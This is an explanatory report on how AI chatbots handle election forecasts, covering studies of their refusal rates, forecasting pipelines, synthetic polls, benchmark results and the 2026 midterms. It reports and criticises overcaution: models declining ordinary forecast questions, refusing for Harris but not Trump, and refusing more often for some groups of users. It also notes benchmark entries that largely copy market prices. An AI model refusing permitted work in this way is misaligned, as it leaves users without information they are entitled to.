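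The questions included "Who will be the winner of the 2024 US presidential election?" and others about the result in each state and control of the House and Senate. Many of the models declined to predict when asked directly. The researchers used APIs and wrote their own system prompt, in which they asked only for a short answer, so these refusals didn't come from instructions in a consumer app. They most likely came from training, although a company can also put filters behind its API.

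Models were also reluctant to compare the candidates. When Cen and colleagues asked which candidate was the most honest, competent or divisive, the refusal rate was above 40% for every trait. This was a rough measure that counted "unsure" and "other" answers as refusals. Perplexity's model refused least. Several other models with low refusal rates also had web search, and the researchers suggested that refusals may be harder to build into a model that retrieves new text from the web.

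The daily record also shows that refusals changed. Before September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered a question about vote shares by saying that an accurate prediction was "not possible". Afterward it typically apologized first and said it couldn't predict the result "with any certainty". The later refusal also included a factual error, saying that Harris and Trump were not yet confirmed as the nominees when both parties had already nominated them.

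On September 24, Claude declined to say how people at different income levels would vote and recommended nonpartisan election sites. The next day, it gave nearly the same refusal but added that lower-income voters may lean Democratic and higher-income voters Republican. The model had no web access, and the researchers queried a fixed version dated June 20, so neither the news nor an announced update explains the difference.

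The evidence doesn't show that policy decisions caused such changes. The September 3 shift appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once, and Cen and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. Two competitors changing their models on the same day would be quite a coincidence, and a change in the researchers' own software could have had the same effect. The researchers also found small, irregular changes in answers even with the models' randomness set to zero.

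Later monitoring found similar swings. AI Watchman, a project Metaxa helps run, puts the same questions to models every week. Its records show that GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion in September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, and returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler don't claim to know why. They argue that someone has to keep such records as events happen, because nobody can find out later what a chatbot would have answered.

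### Working out a forecast from exit-poll answers

Models that wouldn't name a winner often still predicted how voters would answer exit polls. Cen and colleagues used these predictions to calculate the election result each model implied. For every exit-poll question, they had the model estimate how all voters would answer, and then how Trump, Harris and Biden voters would each answer.

Suppose that everyone votes for either Trump or Harris. The percentage of all voters who give some answer must then be an average of the percentages in the two camps, weighted by the size of each camp. If t is Trump's share of the vote,

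all voters = t × (Trump voters) + (1 − t) × (Harris voters)

and therefore

t = (all voters − Harris voters) / (Trump voters − Harris voters)

Suppose a model estimates that 30% of all voters will call crime the most important issue, along with 50% of Trump voters and 10% of Harris voters. Trump's implied vote share is (30 − 10) / (50 − 10), or 50%. If the estimate for all voters were 34%, his implied vote share would be 60%.

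The researchers' calculation used the same idea on a larger scale. It included Biden voters as a third group because some models' training data came from before he left the race. It had one equation for each possible answer on each day up to the election, and a computer searched for the vote shares that best fit the equations, with no share below zero and a total of 100%.

The winner implied by GPT-4o's estimates depended on the exit-poll question. On issues such as education, immigration or climate change, its estimates for all voters looked more like its estimates for Harris voters, but on questions about the candidates or how well the federal government was working, they looked more like its estimates for Trump voters.

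Some questions had no solution. Asked whether life would be better for the next generation, GPT-4o gave a lower figure for all voters than for Trump, Harris or Biden voters separately, which is impossible if the electorate is made up of those groups. With invented figures of 20% for all voters, 30% for Trump voters and 40% for Harris voters, the formula gives Trump 200% of the vote.

The method is also fragile when the two camps give similar answers. If the figures are 32% for Trump voters and 28% for Harris voters, an estimate of 30% for all voters implies a tie, while 31% implies that Trump wins 75% of the vote, so a rounding error could change the implied winner. Some of the disagreement between questions may therefore come from the arithmetic, though this can't explain an estimate for all voters that is lower than the estimate for every group.

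GPT-4o produced each percentage in a separate answer, and nothing required the percentages to be consistent, so it would be a mistake to read them as a prediction that the refusals were hiding. Pressing a model like that for a forecast could yield a number that depended mostly on how someone asked, which is a fairly good reason to decline. The test is weaker evidence about models that can read current polls and forecasts. It also used national vote shares, which don't determine who wins the Electoral College.

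### A refusal for Harris and a number for Trump

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used the same data to test the models on a prediction that is easier to check, the share of voters with a favorable opinion of each candidate. It compared the models' estimates with five polls taken between July and October 2024.

One model, Claude 3 Haiku, gave usable percentages for Trump but refused to give them for Harris, even though the questions were identical except for the name. Its stated aim in refusing was "to avoid making partisan predictions or influencing political outcomes".

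That doesn't show that Anthropic meant to treat the candidates differently. Parikh and colleagues suggested only that refusals may depend on the candidate or on features of the prompt. But paired prompts can detect this kind of one-sided refusal.

The models that did answer weren't reliable either. All nine in the Harris comparison overestimated her favorability, by 10 to 40 points according to the study. The typical estimate was around 60%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put it well above 80%, while the polls showed opinion almost evenly divided. For Trump the errors were mostly 5 to 10 points, and whether they were too high or too low depended on the poll. Giving the models web search didn't consistently help.

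Refusals also make accuracy harder to measure. Parikh and colleagues could score only the models that gave usable numbers, and those may have been the most overconfident. If cautious models drop out of a test, readers can learn little from the average about what those models would have predicted. A fair comparison of election forecasts should report how many questions each model declined along with its score on the rest.

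### Chatbots before the 2026 midterms

In 2026, Evertune, a company that analyzes AI answers for businesses, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features for *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*. By default, all six still declined to forecast a winner, and none would say whom to vote for.

Yet ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity were also among the ten chatbots that named winners when Wheeler ordered them to read the polls and give one answer. The two results are compatible if the refusals were defaults that a firm instruction could override. A filter like the one Gemini had in 2024 would probably have blocked Wheeler's first question.

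The best-documented refusal rates for recent models concern voting advice. *LLMs as voting advice machines* reports rates from 6.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 91.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.2 at 66.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 65%. The older GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused less often than their successors, at 37.5% and 25%. These figures can't be used as refusal rates for forecasts, because a model might reasonably decline to recommend a candidate and still report the odds.

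Voting Monitor, which had collected 274,931 answers by November 1, doesn't provide forecasts. Its *Michigan Senate Race 2026* is labeled "Not a forecast or an endorsement". The chatbots' picks, which are based on voters' priorities, would make poor forecasts. In Maine, polls had the Democrat, Troy Jackson, ahead by 0.7 points, while the picks favored the Republican, Susan Collins, by 12. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown led by 4.6 points in the polls and by 23 in the picks.

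The site also found that when the four chatbots got the same question, at least one named a different candidate 42% of the time. Someone whose chatbot declines to predict the Senate result may therefore still get a candidate's name by asking it about oil drilling or health care, and another chatbot may give a different name.

### Do the reasons for refusing hold up?

Chatbots still make factual errors about elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of election answers from four leading chatbots contained at least one factual error. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 answered questions about voting accurately and completely 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Muse Spark, which twice gave the date of Election Day as November 4, a day late.

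These errors are a better argument for care with facts than for refusing to forecast. A voter who turns up on the wrong day loses their vote, while one who hears that a party has a 75% chance of winning loses nothing if the other party wins. Companies that let their chatbots answer questions about voting have already accepted the more serious risk. The possibility of error is a good reason to decline when a model has no current information, but a weak reason to withhold a published forecast that the model has just read and can attribute.

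The argument that forecasts could influence voters rests on evidence about persuasion. Metaxa and Engler cite experiments in which AI-written messages on policy persuaded people about as well as messages by ordinary people. In another study, which covered 19 models and more than 700 political issues, answers with many factual claims persuaded best. Those studies tested arguments, and a probability isn't an argument for any candidate, so they can't show that a forecast changes votes. They do give companies a reason to test whether it does before assuming that it doesn't.

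A model that declines to forecast can still influence users in the rest of the conversation. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's answers moved slightly toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, when its memory of earlier chats was on. Algorithms+Elections Project traced the slant mainly to what the answers emphasized, since they almost never recommended a candidate. The effect was small and the analysis preliminary, but a ban on predictions would not address it.

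Companies may also refuse in order to avoid looking partisan. A chatbot that says the Republicans will probably lose the Senate is bound to annoy some Republicans, even if every forecaster agrees. But uneven refusals can look partisan too, as with Claude 3 Haiku and Harris or ChatGPT and the Conservatives. Refusals can also vary by user. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which models refused more often when the user had weaker English, less education or a background outside the United States.

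When a chatbot refuses to forecast an election, some users surely go somewhere worse, as critics of refusals say, but others find something better. *How to Prompt an Election Forecast from Scratch* (Ebanks 2026) reports that ElectIt, a midterm forecast published by the political scientists Danny Ebanks, Gary King and Jonathan Katz, drew about 690,000 users. It is unknown how many of them had first asked a chatbot. The average visit lasted just over a minute, which isn't long to absorb a statistical forecast.

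People who are willing to search may lose less information from a refusal than it seems. In one experiment that Metaxa and Engler describe, people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who used Google Search. People who stop at the refusal lose more, especially if they are told that elections can't be predicted. "I can't give you reliable odds because my information ends in March" is an honest reason to decline, and the user can tell from it what to look for next.

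## How a language model arrives at an election probability

A chatbot that gives odds may write the number in one go or produce it through a long routine of searching, forecasting and checking. Cassi, an AI forecasting company, uses a long routine, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds outlined in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* in January 2026. At the time, Cassi shared second place on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with human ones. By July it had the top-ranked AI system there, with much the same design, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

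Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions and turns them into search queries. It retrieves current pages and filters them for relevance and recency. More than one model then makes a forecast (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in the January version), and another model analyzes their reasoning and produces a final probability. If the question comes from a prediction platform, the system compares its answer with the market price and lets a model reconsider when the two are far apart.

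### Settling the question and finding evidence

A forecast needs a rule for judging afterward whether the event happened. For control of the Senate, the rule has to cover how ties and independents count. Even professionals sometimes get this wrong. FutureSearch, which generates forecasting questions automatically, estimates that the forecasting platform Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems. Without a clear rule, a chatbot can average answers to different questions.

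The next step is to search for evidence. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater on 64 prediction-market questions that were still open when it answered. Its Brier score was 0.10 with web search. Without search it was 0.36, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The system couldn't see market prices in either case.

Searching works better in stages. In another Bridgewater test, a model that chose each query after reading the earlier results beat one that wrote three queries at the start. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that also updates a short written record after every search. The record contains the main evidence on each side, the questions still open and the current probability, which starts at 50%. Removing the record reduced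 accuracy about two-thirds as much as removing web search did.

For a live forecast, filtering by date removes outdated pages, such as a September poll of a candidate who has since dropped out. Researchers who test a system on past events, such as the 2024 election, also have to remove pages written later, because the system could otherwise score well by finding the result. Alur and colleagues describe how a search for "Google stock price analysis" might return the price the system is supposed to predict. They estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked information in ways like this, though removing suspect answers barely changed the score.

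A base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before, gives the forecast a starting point. Wheeler notes that the president's party lost House seats in 18 of the last 20 midterms, which suggests a 90% chance of losing some seats. That rate is a poor guide to the Senate, where only about a third of the seats are up and the result depends heavily on which states they are in. A badly matched base rate can make a forecast less accurate. In Murphy's tests, general base rates made almost no difference to the full system, and they made a model without search less accurate on questions about economic and other data.

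### Weighing polls and market prices

Poll-based models weigh evidence by fixed rules. In the last two weeks of a campaign, FiftyPlusOne cuts a poll's weight by about 14% a day, so a week-old poll counts roughly a third as much as a new one. It shifts polls sponsored by campaigns or partisan groups about 2 points toward the other side and halves their weight. It relies more on polls in races with many of them. By Election Day, a typical House forecast is about half polls, 40% fundamentals and 10% expert ratings.

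A language model has no set weights for polls unless a developer supplies them. It might call one poll "an outlier" and another "encouraging", and the user can't check whether it would treat similar polls the same way in another state.

A model that is given a market price can still forecast less accurately than the price itself. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studied 856 contracts on Kalshi, a US prediction market, about whether a company would use a particular word in a call with investors. When the model received the market price along with the other material, its Brier score was 0.167, worse than the price alone, which scored 0.140. Telling the model to start from the price and revise it using the evidence improved its score to 0.147. Only a blend of 70% market price and 30% revised forecast beat the market, narrowly, with a score of 0.139.

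In their example, the market is at 45% and the model at 80%, so the blend is 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 80 = 55.5%. For a broader set of markets on politics, economics and technology, Alur and colleagues found that the best mix was about one-third model and two-thirds market. Neither result is specific to elections. A market on control of the Senate attracts far more attention than one on the wording of an investor call, so its price is probably harder to improve on.

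### Why one forecast isn't enough

A language model may give two different probabilities when asked the same question twice. It may find different pages or start from a different base rate, and its output is partly random. Averaging the answers helps because the Brier score, where lower is better, squares the error. If two runs give 60% and 80% and the event happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. The averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09.

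Alur and colleagues used ten runs per question and Murphy used five. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 86% of the winning bots in a fall 2025 tournament combined several forecasts. When Alur and colleagues had a model pick the best of ten forecasts, it did worse than a simple average, and models gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results by telling the model to identify where the forecasts disagreed, search for facts to resolve the disagreement, and replace the average only when it was highly confident in the change.

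Some systems then correct for underconfidence. Alur and colleagues found that their models hedged toward 50%, so that an event with a true chance of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. They corrected this with a formula that pushes forecasts away from the middle:

p′ = p^√3 / (p^√3 + (1 − p)^√3)

Here p is the original probability and p′ is the corrected one. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, 75% becomes 87%, and 50% stays at 50%.

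Researchers disagree about whether this step is still worthwhile. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a correction of this kind improved tournament bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But Cassi found current models broadly well calibrated and so leaves it out, and it made little difference to Murphy's system. It could easily make election forecasts worse. If a chatbot has taken 75% from a well-calibrated poll-based model, stretching it to 87% makes the forecast overconfident.

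An ordinary chatbot reply leaves out most of this routine, but it is closer to a serious system than it may seem. xAI's entry, which tied with Cassi's in January, gave a Grok model the question and its usual search tools, generated eight forecasts and averaged them. A reply from a chatbot with web search resembles one of those eight forecasts. The user can't tell from one reply whether a second would give a much different probability, though asking again in a few fresh conversations would give some idea.

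### From a poll lead to control of a chamber

Suppose a candidate leads by 3 points and the polling error in that lead has a standard deviation of 5 points. The lead is then 3/5, or 0.6, standard deviations above a tie. If polling errors follow a bell curve, the candidate has about a 73% chance of winning. The Silver Bulletin example that gave 88% used a 5-point margin of error, which is only about half as much uncertainty as a 5-point standard deviation.

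Suppose a party needs two such seats. If the polling errors are independent, its chance of winning both is 0.73 × 0.73, or about 53%. If the errors are identical, the party wins both seats or neither, and its chance stays at 73%. Real errors fall between these cases, and with a correlation of 0.5 the chance is about 59%.

The gap grows with the number of seats. A party that had to win four races like this one would have a 28% chance if the errors were independent and 73% if they were identical. Assuming independence can also make a party's chances look too good. If the party needs only one of two such seats, its chance is 92% with independent errors, because it fails only by losing both, and 73% with identical errors. A forecast for control of the Senate can therefore be badly wrong even if the odds in every state are right.

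Past elections give good reason to expect polls to miss in the same direction across many races. According to FiftyPlusOne, polls understated Republican support nearly everywhere in 2016 and 2020 and underestimated Democrats in 2012 and 2022. Each of its simulations draws a national error that moves every seat together, then adds errors for the chamber, the region and the individual race. If the national error is 3 points, a party that leads by 2 points in five states could lose all five. A model that treated those races as independent would give that outcome a very low probability.

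*Reconciling District Prediction Markets and Seat-Count Buckets in U.S. Midterm Elections* (Tan and Xiao, 2026) found the same problem in betting prices. Kalshi had a contract on the winner in each of the 435 House districts and others on the total number of Democratic seats. When Tan and Xiao combined the district prices for July 30 as if the races were independent, they got a much narrower range of likely totals than the prices of the seat-total contracts implied.

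To widen the range of seat totals implied by the district prices, the researchers added a national factor that affected every district. It implied a correlation of less than 0.06 between any two districts, but even a correlation that small matters because 435 districts form more than 94,000 pairs. Even then, the district prices matched the prices for the total only after the researchers lowered the Democrats' odds in the districts and flattened the prices for the total. They don't claim to know which set of prices was closer to the truth. A chatbot that only added up the district prices would have missed the disagreement.

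### Stale data, copied prices and repeated sources

The day before the 2024 presidential election, Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick published *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024), a forecast from a language model without web search. They asked the model what share of the vote each candidate would get in each state and used the probabilities it assigned to different numbers as its forecast. They then combined the states as if they were independent, which gave Kamala Harris a 95% chance of winning.

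Both shortcuts probably contributed. The model's information was out of date, and assuming that states are independent makes small leads in several swing states look like a near certainty. The same method had matched the 2020 results to within half a point per state on average, almost certainly because those results were in the training data. A model's accuracy on past elections therefore doesn't show how well it will forecast the next one.

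Current information can also reverse a chatbot's answer. In an informal test of October 19, 2026, Wheeler compared forecasts from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi, Mistral, Perplexity, Qwen and Meta's chatbot. With polls and markets to read, all ten picked the Democrats to win the Senate. Wheeler then told them to reason from the map, history and the national mood instead, and six switched to the Republicans, giving them a 55% to 65% chance of keeping the Senate. All ten still picked the Democrats to win the House, with probabilities from 68% to 92%.

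The case for the Republicans was reasonable, since most of the seats they were defending were in Republican-leaning states, but some of the details were wrong. Meta's chatbot used the 2024 Senate map, and another chatbot had the Democrats "picking up" the governorship of Maine, which they already held. Wheeler praised Qwen for counting the seats each party was defending, but Qwen's total of 33 was two short, probably because it left out special elections.

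The second round tested more than old knowledge, because Perplexity had current figures. Even so, Perplexity switched to the Republicans when Wheeler told it to stop relying on forecasters. We also can't tell from the test how much the polls and prices improved accuracy.

A chatbot that looks up current figures may do little more than repeat a market price. The benchmark ForecastBench shows its forecasters the price for each market question. In a pseudonymous analysis, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price, and none reliably beat it after adjusting for the number of tests. One leading entry was within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of questions, though Dominus cautions that such a resemblance doesn't prove copying. Still, Murphy found that on market questions, several leading systems, including Cassi's, were statistically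 indistinguishable from one that just returned the price.

A price copied from a prediction market can be a good forecast, but the user may mistake it for a second opinion and feel reassured when it matches Polymarket. Copying also fails for elections that have no market, such as most local races, and a system's score on questions with a price may be weak evidence of how well it would forecast those elections.

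Reading more sources doesn't help much if they all rest on the same information. In late October, Tully (2026) reported in *Top data scientist sees Republican Senate chances rise slightly* that a Northwestern data scientist's model favored the Democrats to take the Senate. That model uses prediction-market prices, so a chatbot that read both the article and the markets would have counted the same evidence twice. Three days later, Kimmins (2026) reported in *Nate Silver Makes Bold Senate Call Days Before Election* that Silver's model put the Democrats at 79%. Traders follow Silver, so his figure wasn't fully independent of the market prices either.

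Counting the same evidence twice makes a forecast too confident. If the odds start even and two sources with separate evidence each point to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, the combined odds are 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second source merely repeats the first, the probability should stay at 75%. Averaging the forecasts avoids this inflation, but repeated forecasts can still outweigh one that disagrees. Three copies of a 75% forecast and one independent forecast of 55% average 70%, while counting the copies once gives 65%.

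According to Wheeler, the unanimous picks in his first round were based on the same four sources: Kalshi, Polymarket, the Cook Political Report's ratings and an average of national polls. If a user asks three chatbots and gets similar answers, all three may be relying on those sources.

### Synthetic polls

Language models can also stand in for voters. In a synthetic poll, researchers describe an imaginary person by age, education, party and other traits, ask a model how that person would vote, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of people.

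In an early and influential test in 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave a model descriptions of thousands of real participants in the American National Election Studies between 2012 and 2020. The model's answers matched those people's actual votes about 90% of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. Party loyalty alone predicts most Americans' votes, and the model may have learned about those elections in training, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Bradshaw and colleagues also cite research attributing part of the method's success to shortcuts in the descriptions.

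Other researchers soon found weaknesses in the technique. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that it worked much better for majority groups, especially white people, than for others. In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers varied far less than real ones, and that results from the same prompt changed over three months.

Verasight tested synthetic polls on 14 competitive Senate races. For each race, it drew 1,000 imaginary voters to match the state's population, its 2024 vote and current national figures on party identification, then used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate how each would vote. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and G. Elliott Morris, who built FiftyPlusOne's model, co-wrote its report. But Verasight fixed its forecasts five weeks before the vote, so it couldn't adjust them to fit the outcome.

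| | Synthetic polls | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss and so gives large misses more weight. Verasight used preliminary returns from two days after the election, so late-counted votes could change the figures slightly.

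Much of the difference came from the lean toward Republicans. If we subtract each method's average lean, the remaining error is about 6.0 points for the synthetic polls and 5.1 for the real ones. One likely cause of the lean is that Verasight matched its imaginary voters to the 2024 electorate, which was more favorable to Republicans. The comparison is suggestive but far from conclusive, because it covers only 14 races and their errors are partly shared. A difference of one correctly called winner means very little in a sample this small.

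The simulated voters split in the right direction along most demographic lines, but the gaps between groups were too small. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. These people's choices are the hardest to guess from party loyalty, and a pollster learns the most by asking them.

In a synthetic poll, a language model answers as imaginary voters. Adding more of them doesn't help in the same way that adding people to a real poll reduces sampling error, because one model answers for all of them and repeats its mistakes. FiftyPlusOne leaves synthetic polls out of its forecast because it regards them as predictions, not samples of public opinion. A chatbot that finds one online and counts it as an ordinary poll mistakes another model's output for voters' answers.

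## How accurate the forecasts have been

Nobody seems to have collected win probabilities from ordinary chatbots for the 2026 races and scored them against the results. The evidence on chatbots' accuracy is therefore indirect. It comes from general forecasting tests, in which elections are a small part, and from the track records of the poll-based models and prediction markets that chatbots tend to copy.

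### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Each round has 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, and Epoch AI points out that this prevents a model from scoring well by remembering the answers. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and similar records. The other half are "market questions", which FRI takes from Polymarket and three other forecasting platforms.

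FRI reports accuracy on a scale it calls the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Someone who always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50, while a perfect forecaster has an index of 100. Because forecasters answer different questions, FRI first adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score on the day the forecasts are due from the forecaster's score. A forecaster who scores 0.08 on questions where the market scored 0.10 is 0.02 better than the market. The overall result is a simple average of the two halves.

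In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several AI systems and superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't establish that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, but Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first named AI entry to do so. FRI said its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

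### Objections to the comparison

The human scores date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one round of questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that FRI was comparing improving machines with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and updated little. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, also by Good Judgment, said the company normally puts at least 16 superforecasters on a question and lets them revise their answers. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, but its objection is fair, because FRI found parity with individuals working quickly, and a team might have done better.

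The old baseline also makes the published scores easy to misread. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of them had changed a forecast. Dominus traced the drop to FRI's scale, which depends on the average difficulty of all market questions so far. Comparing the superforecasters' April score with Cassi's August score of 76.6 would wrongly suggest that people were still ahead.

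Good Judgment also complained that many questions reward looking things up. Even the market questions include whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Elections fall between these and the novel crises that Good Judgment's clients ask about, because a forecaster can look up polls and past results but has only a few comparable elections to learn from.

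The most serious objection is that models can score well by copying the market prices that FRI includes with the market questions. An earlier FRI analysis found that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who only submitted the price would earn an index of 70.93, and that three-quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored no better. Superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 4.67 points higher than that, and Cassi's system scored 5.67 points higher.

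FRI runs its own plain models with and without the market price. Their typical index was 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, still worse than copying that price. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and found that superforecasters added far more information than the models in the one round with public human forecasts.

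The *Financial Times* compared an AI system's forecasts of US interest-rate decisions with those of markets and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market, largely by relying on it. For a county race with no market, 51.5 is probably a better guide than 68.1 to what a plain model can do.

FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. The forecasting platform Metaculus already has a current human baseline from its summer 2026 contest, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That gap was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

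These results make parity more believable, at least for the best systems. But people still took the top four places in the individual ranking, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

### A tuned system and an ordinary chatbot

Systems like Cassi's are built for forecasting and use repeated searches and several models. Alur and colleagues had already reported in November 2025 that such a system performed about as well as superforecasters. Someone who asks a chatbot about the Senate is using a much simpler system.

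In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models for probabilities on Polymarket questions, without giving them web search or the market price. On questions that closed after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Using the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the probability for every question would have scored about 0.216, so these models were slightly more accurate than that baseline.

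Even those scores may overstate the models' accuracy, because Anthropic trained three of the four on data from after June 2025, which could include some of the outcomes. But current chatbots may forecast better than the scores suggest, since all four models are now old and chatbots usually search the web.

Only 64 of the 1,502 questions in that part of the test, about 4%, concerned politics, and not all of those would have been about elections. On the political questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.219, worse than the older Opus 4.1's 0.179, but with so few questions the difference could easily be due to chance. ForecastBench isn't much more helpful for judging election forecasts, because half of its questions come from databases that have little to do with elections, and FRI's July results don't include a separate score for elections.

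A model with a news search is closer to what users have. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that combined Gemini 2.5 Pro with a news service and came 23rd out of more than 500 entrants in Metaculus's fall 2025 cup. But among the 42 entrants who answered most of the questions, 23rd place was slightly below the middle. By May 2026, off-the-shelf models were approaching the combined forecast of Metaculus's users but remained well short of its professionals, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A current chatbot with search is probably better than that, though how much better on elections is a guess.

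Wheeler's informal test allows a rough score for the midterms. Without using polls or markets, six of the ten chatbots gave Republicans a 55% to 65% chance of keeping the Senate. Those forecasts earn Brier scores between 0.30 and 0.42, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would earn. All ten chatbots did better on the House, scoring between 0.006 and 0.10. The picks they made after reading the polls and markets were all correct, but can't be scored this way because they didn't include probabilities.

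The only formal test of AI on the 2026 Senate races seems to be Verasight's, in which synthetic polls did somewhat worse than real polling averages. The test measured errors in vote margins, so its results can't be compared with forecasts of a candidate's odds of winning.

### The 2026 midterms

The human forecasters and markets mostly did well. Morris (2026) reports in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* that Democrats took the Senate and won or were on course to win 255 to 260 of the 435 House seats. Almost everyone had expected them to win the House, while estimates of their odds in the Senate ranged from near even to better than four to one. The polling company Focaldata published its final odds in *US midterm elections 2026* on the morning of the vote.

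| Forecaster | Chance of a Democratic Senate | Brier score | Chance of a Democratic House | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin | 82% | 0.032 | 96% | 0.0016 |
| FiftyPlusOne | 79% | 0.044 | 98% | 0.0004 |
| Polymarket | 76% | 0.058 | 94.5% | 0.0030 |
| Kalshi | 75.5% | 0.060 | 94% | 0.0036 |
| VoteHub | 68% | 0.102 | 89% | 0.0121 |
| Focaldata | 67% | 0.109 | 99% | 0.0001 |
| Decision Desk HQ | 65% | 0.123 | 84% | 0.0256 |
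| The Economist | about 52% | 0.230 | 93% | 0.0049 |

Each score is the squared difference between 1 and the forecast probability of a Democratic win, since Democrats won both chambers. Morris's published scores differ slightly from some of these, probably because he used unrounded probabilities. He gave VoteHub at least 0.13 for the Senate, which implies a forecast of 64% or less, so he may have used an earlier figure than the 68% from the eve of the vote.

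Morris was grading his own model, FiftyPlusOne, which he ranked first on the House and second on the Senate among the forecasters he tracked. He didn't include Focaldata, which was at least as confident of a Democratic House. *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats* (Morris and Marriner, 2026) had put FiftyPlusOne's House figure at 99% that morning, not 98%. None of this matters much, because all the House scores are tiny.

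Another of his comparisons is weaker evidence than it sounds. From August 1 to Election Day, FiftyPlusOne's odds for control of each chamber scored better than Kalshi's on all 95 days. Democrats won, so whichever source gave them the higher chance on a given day got the better score. FiftyPlusOne gave them the higher chance throughout, so the 95 days shouldn't be counted as 95 separate successes.

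The *New York Times* made a more independent comparison, which covered individual races. According to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), markets did no better than forecasts built from polls and other indicators for most of the campaign, but did better as Election Day approached and the polls became outdated. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, accepted that markets had beaten his model on individual races in the final days, but noted that his final odds for control of both chambers were still better. This suggests that a chatbot should give poll-based models at least as much weight as markets in August and rely somewhat more on markets in the last week.

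Markets also had some clear misses. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) cited South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat the Republican Darline Graham. Reuters also quoted an unnamed source who put the accuracy of Polymarket's election forecasts at about 98%. If that means the share of races the favorite won, it isn't very impressive, because most House seats are safe and easy to call. A few days before the midterms, Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quoted the *Wall Street Journal* on surprises earlier in the year in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin.

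Forecasts from early in the campaign were less successful on the Senate. *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026) describes a set of midterm forecasts that political scientists published in the journal *PS*. All of them predicted that Democrats would win the House, but most predicted a narrow Republican win in the Senate. A chatbot that relied on academic work alone could have confidently given users the wrong forecast for the Senate.

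### What one election can show

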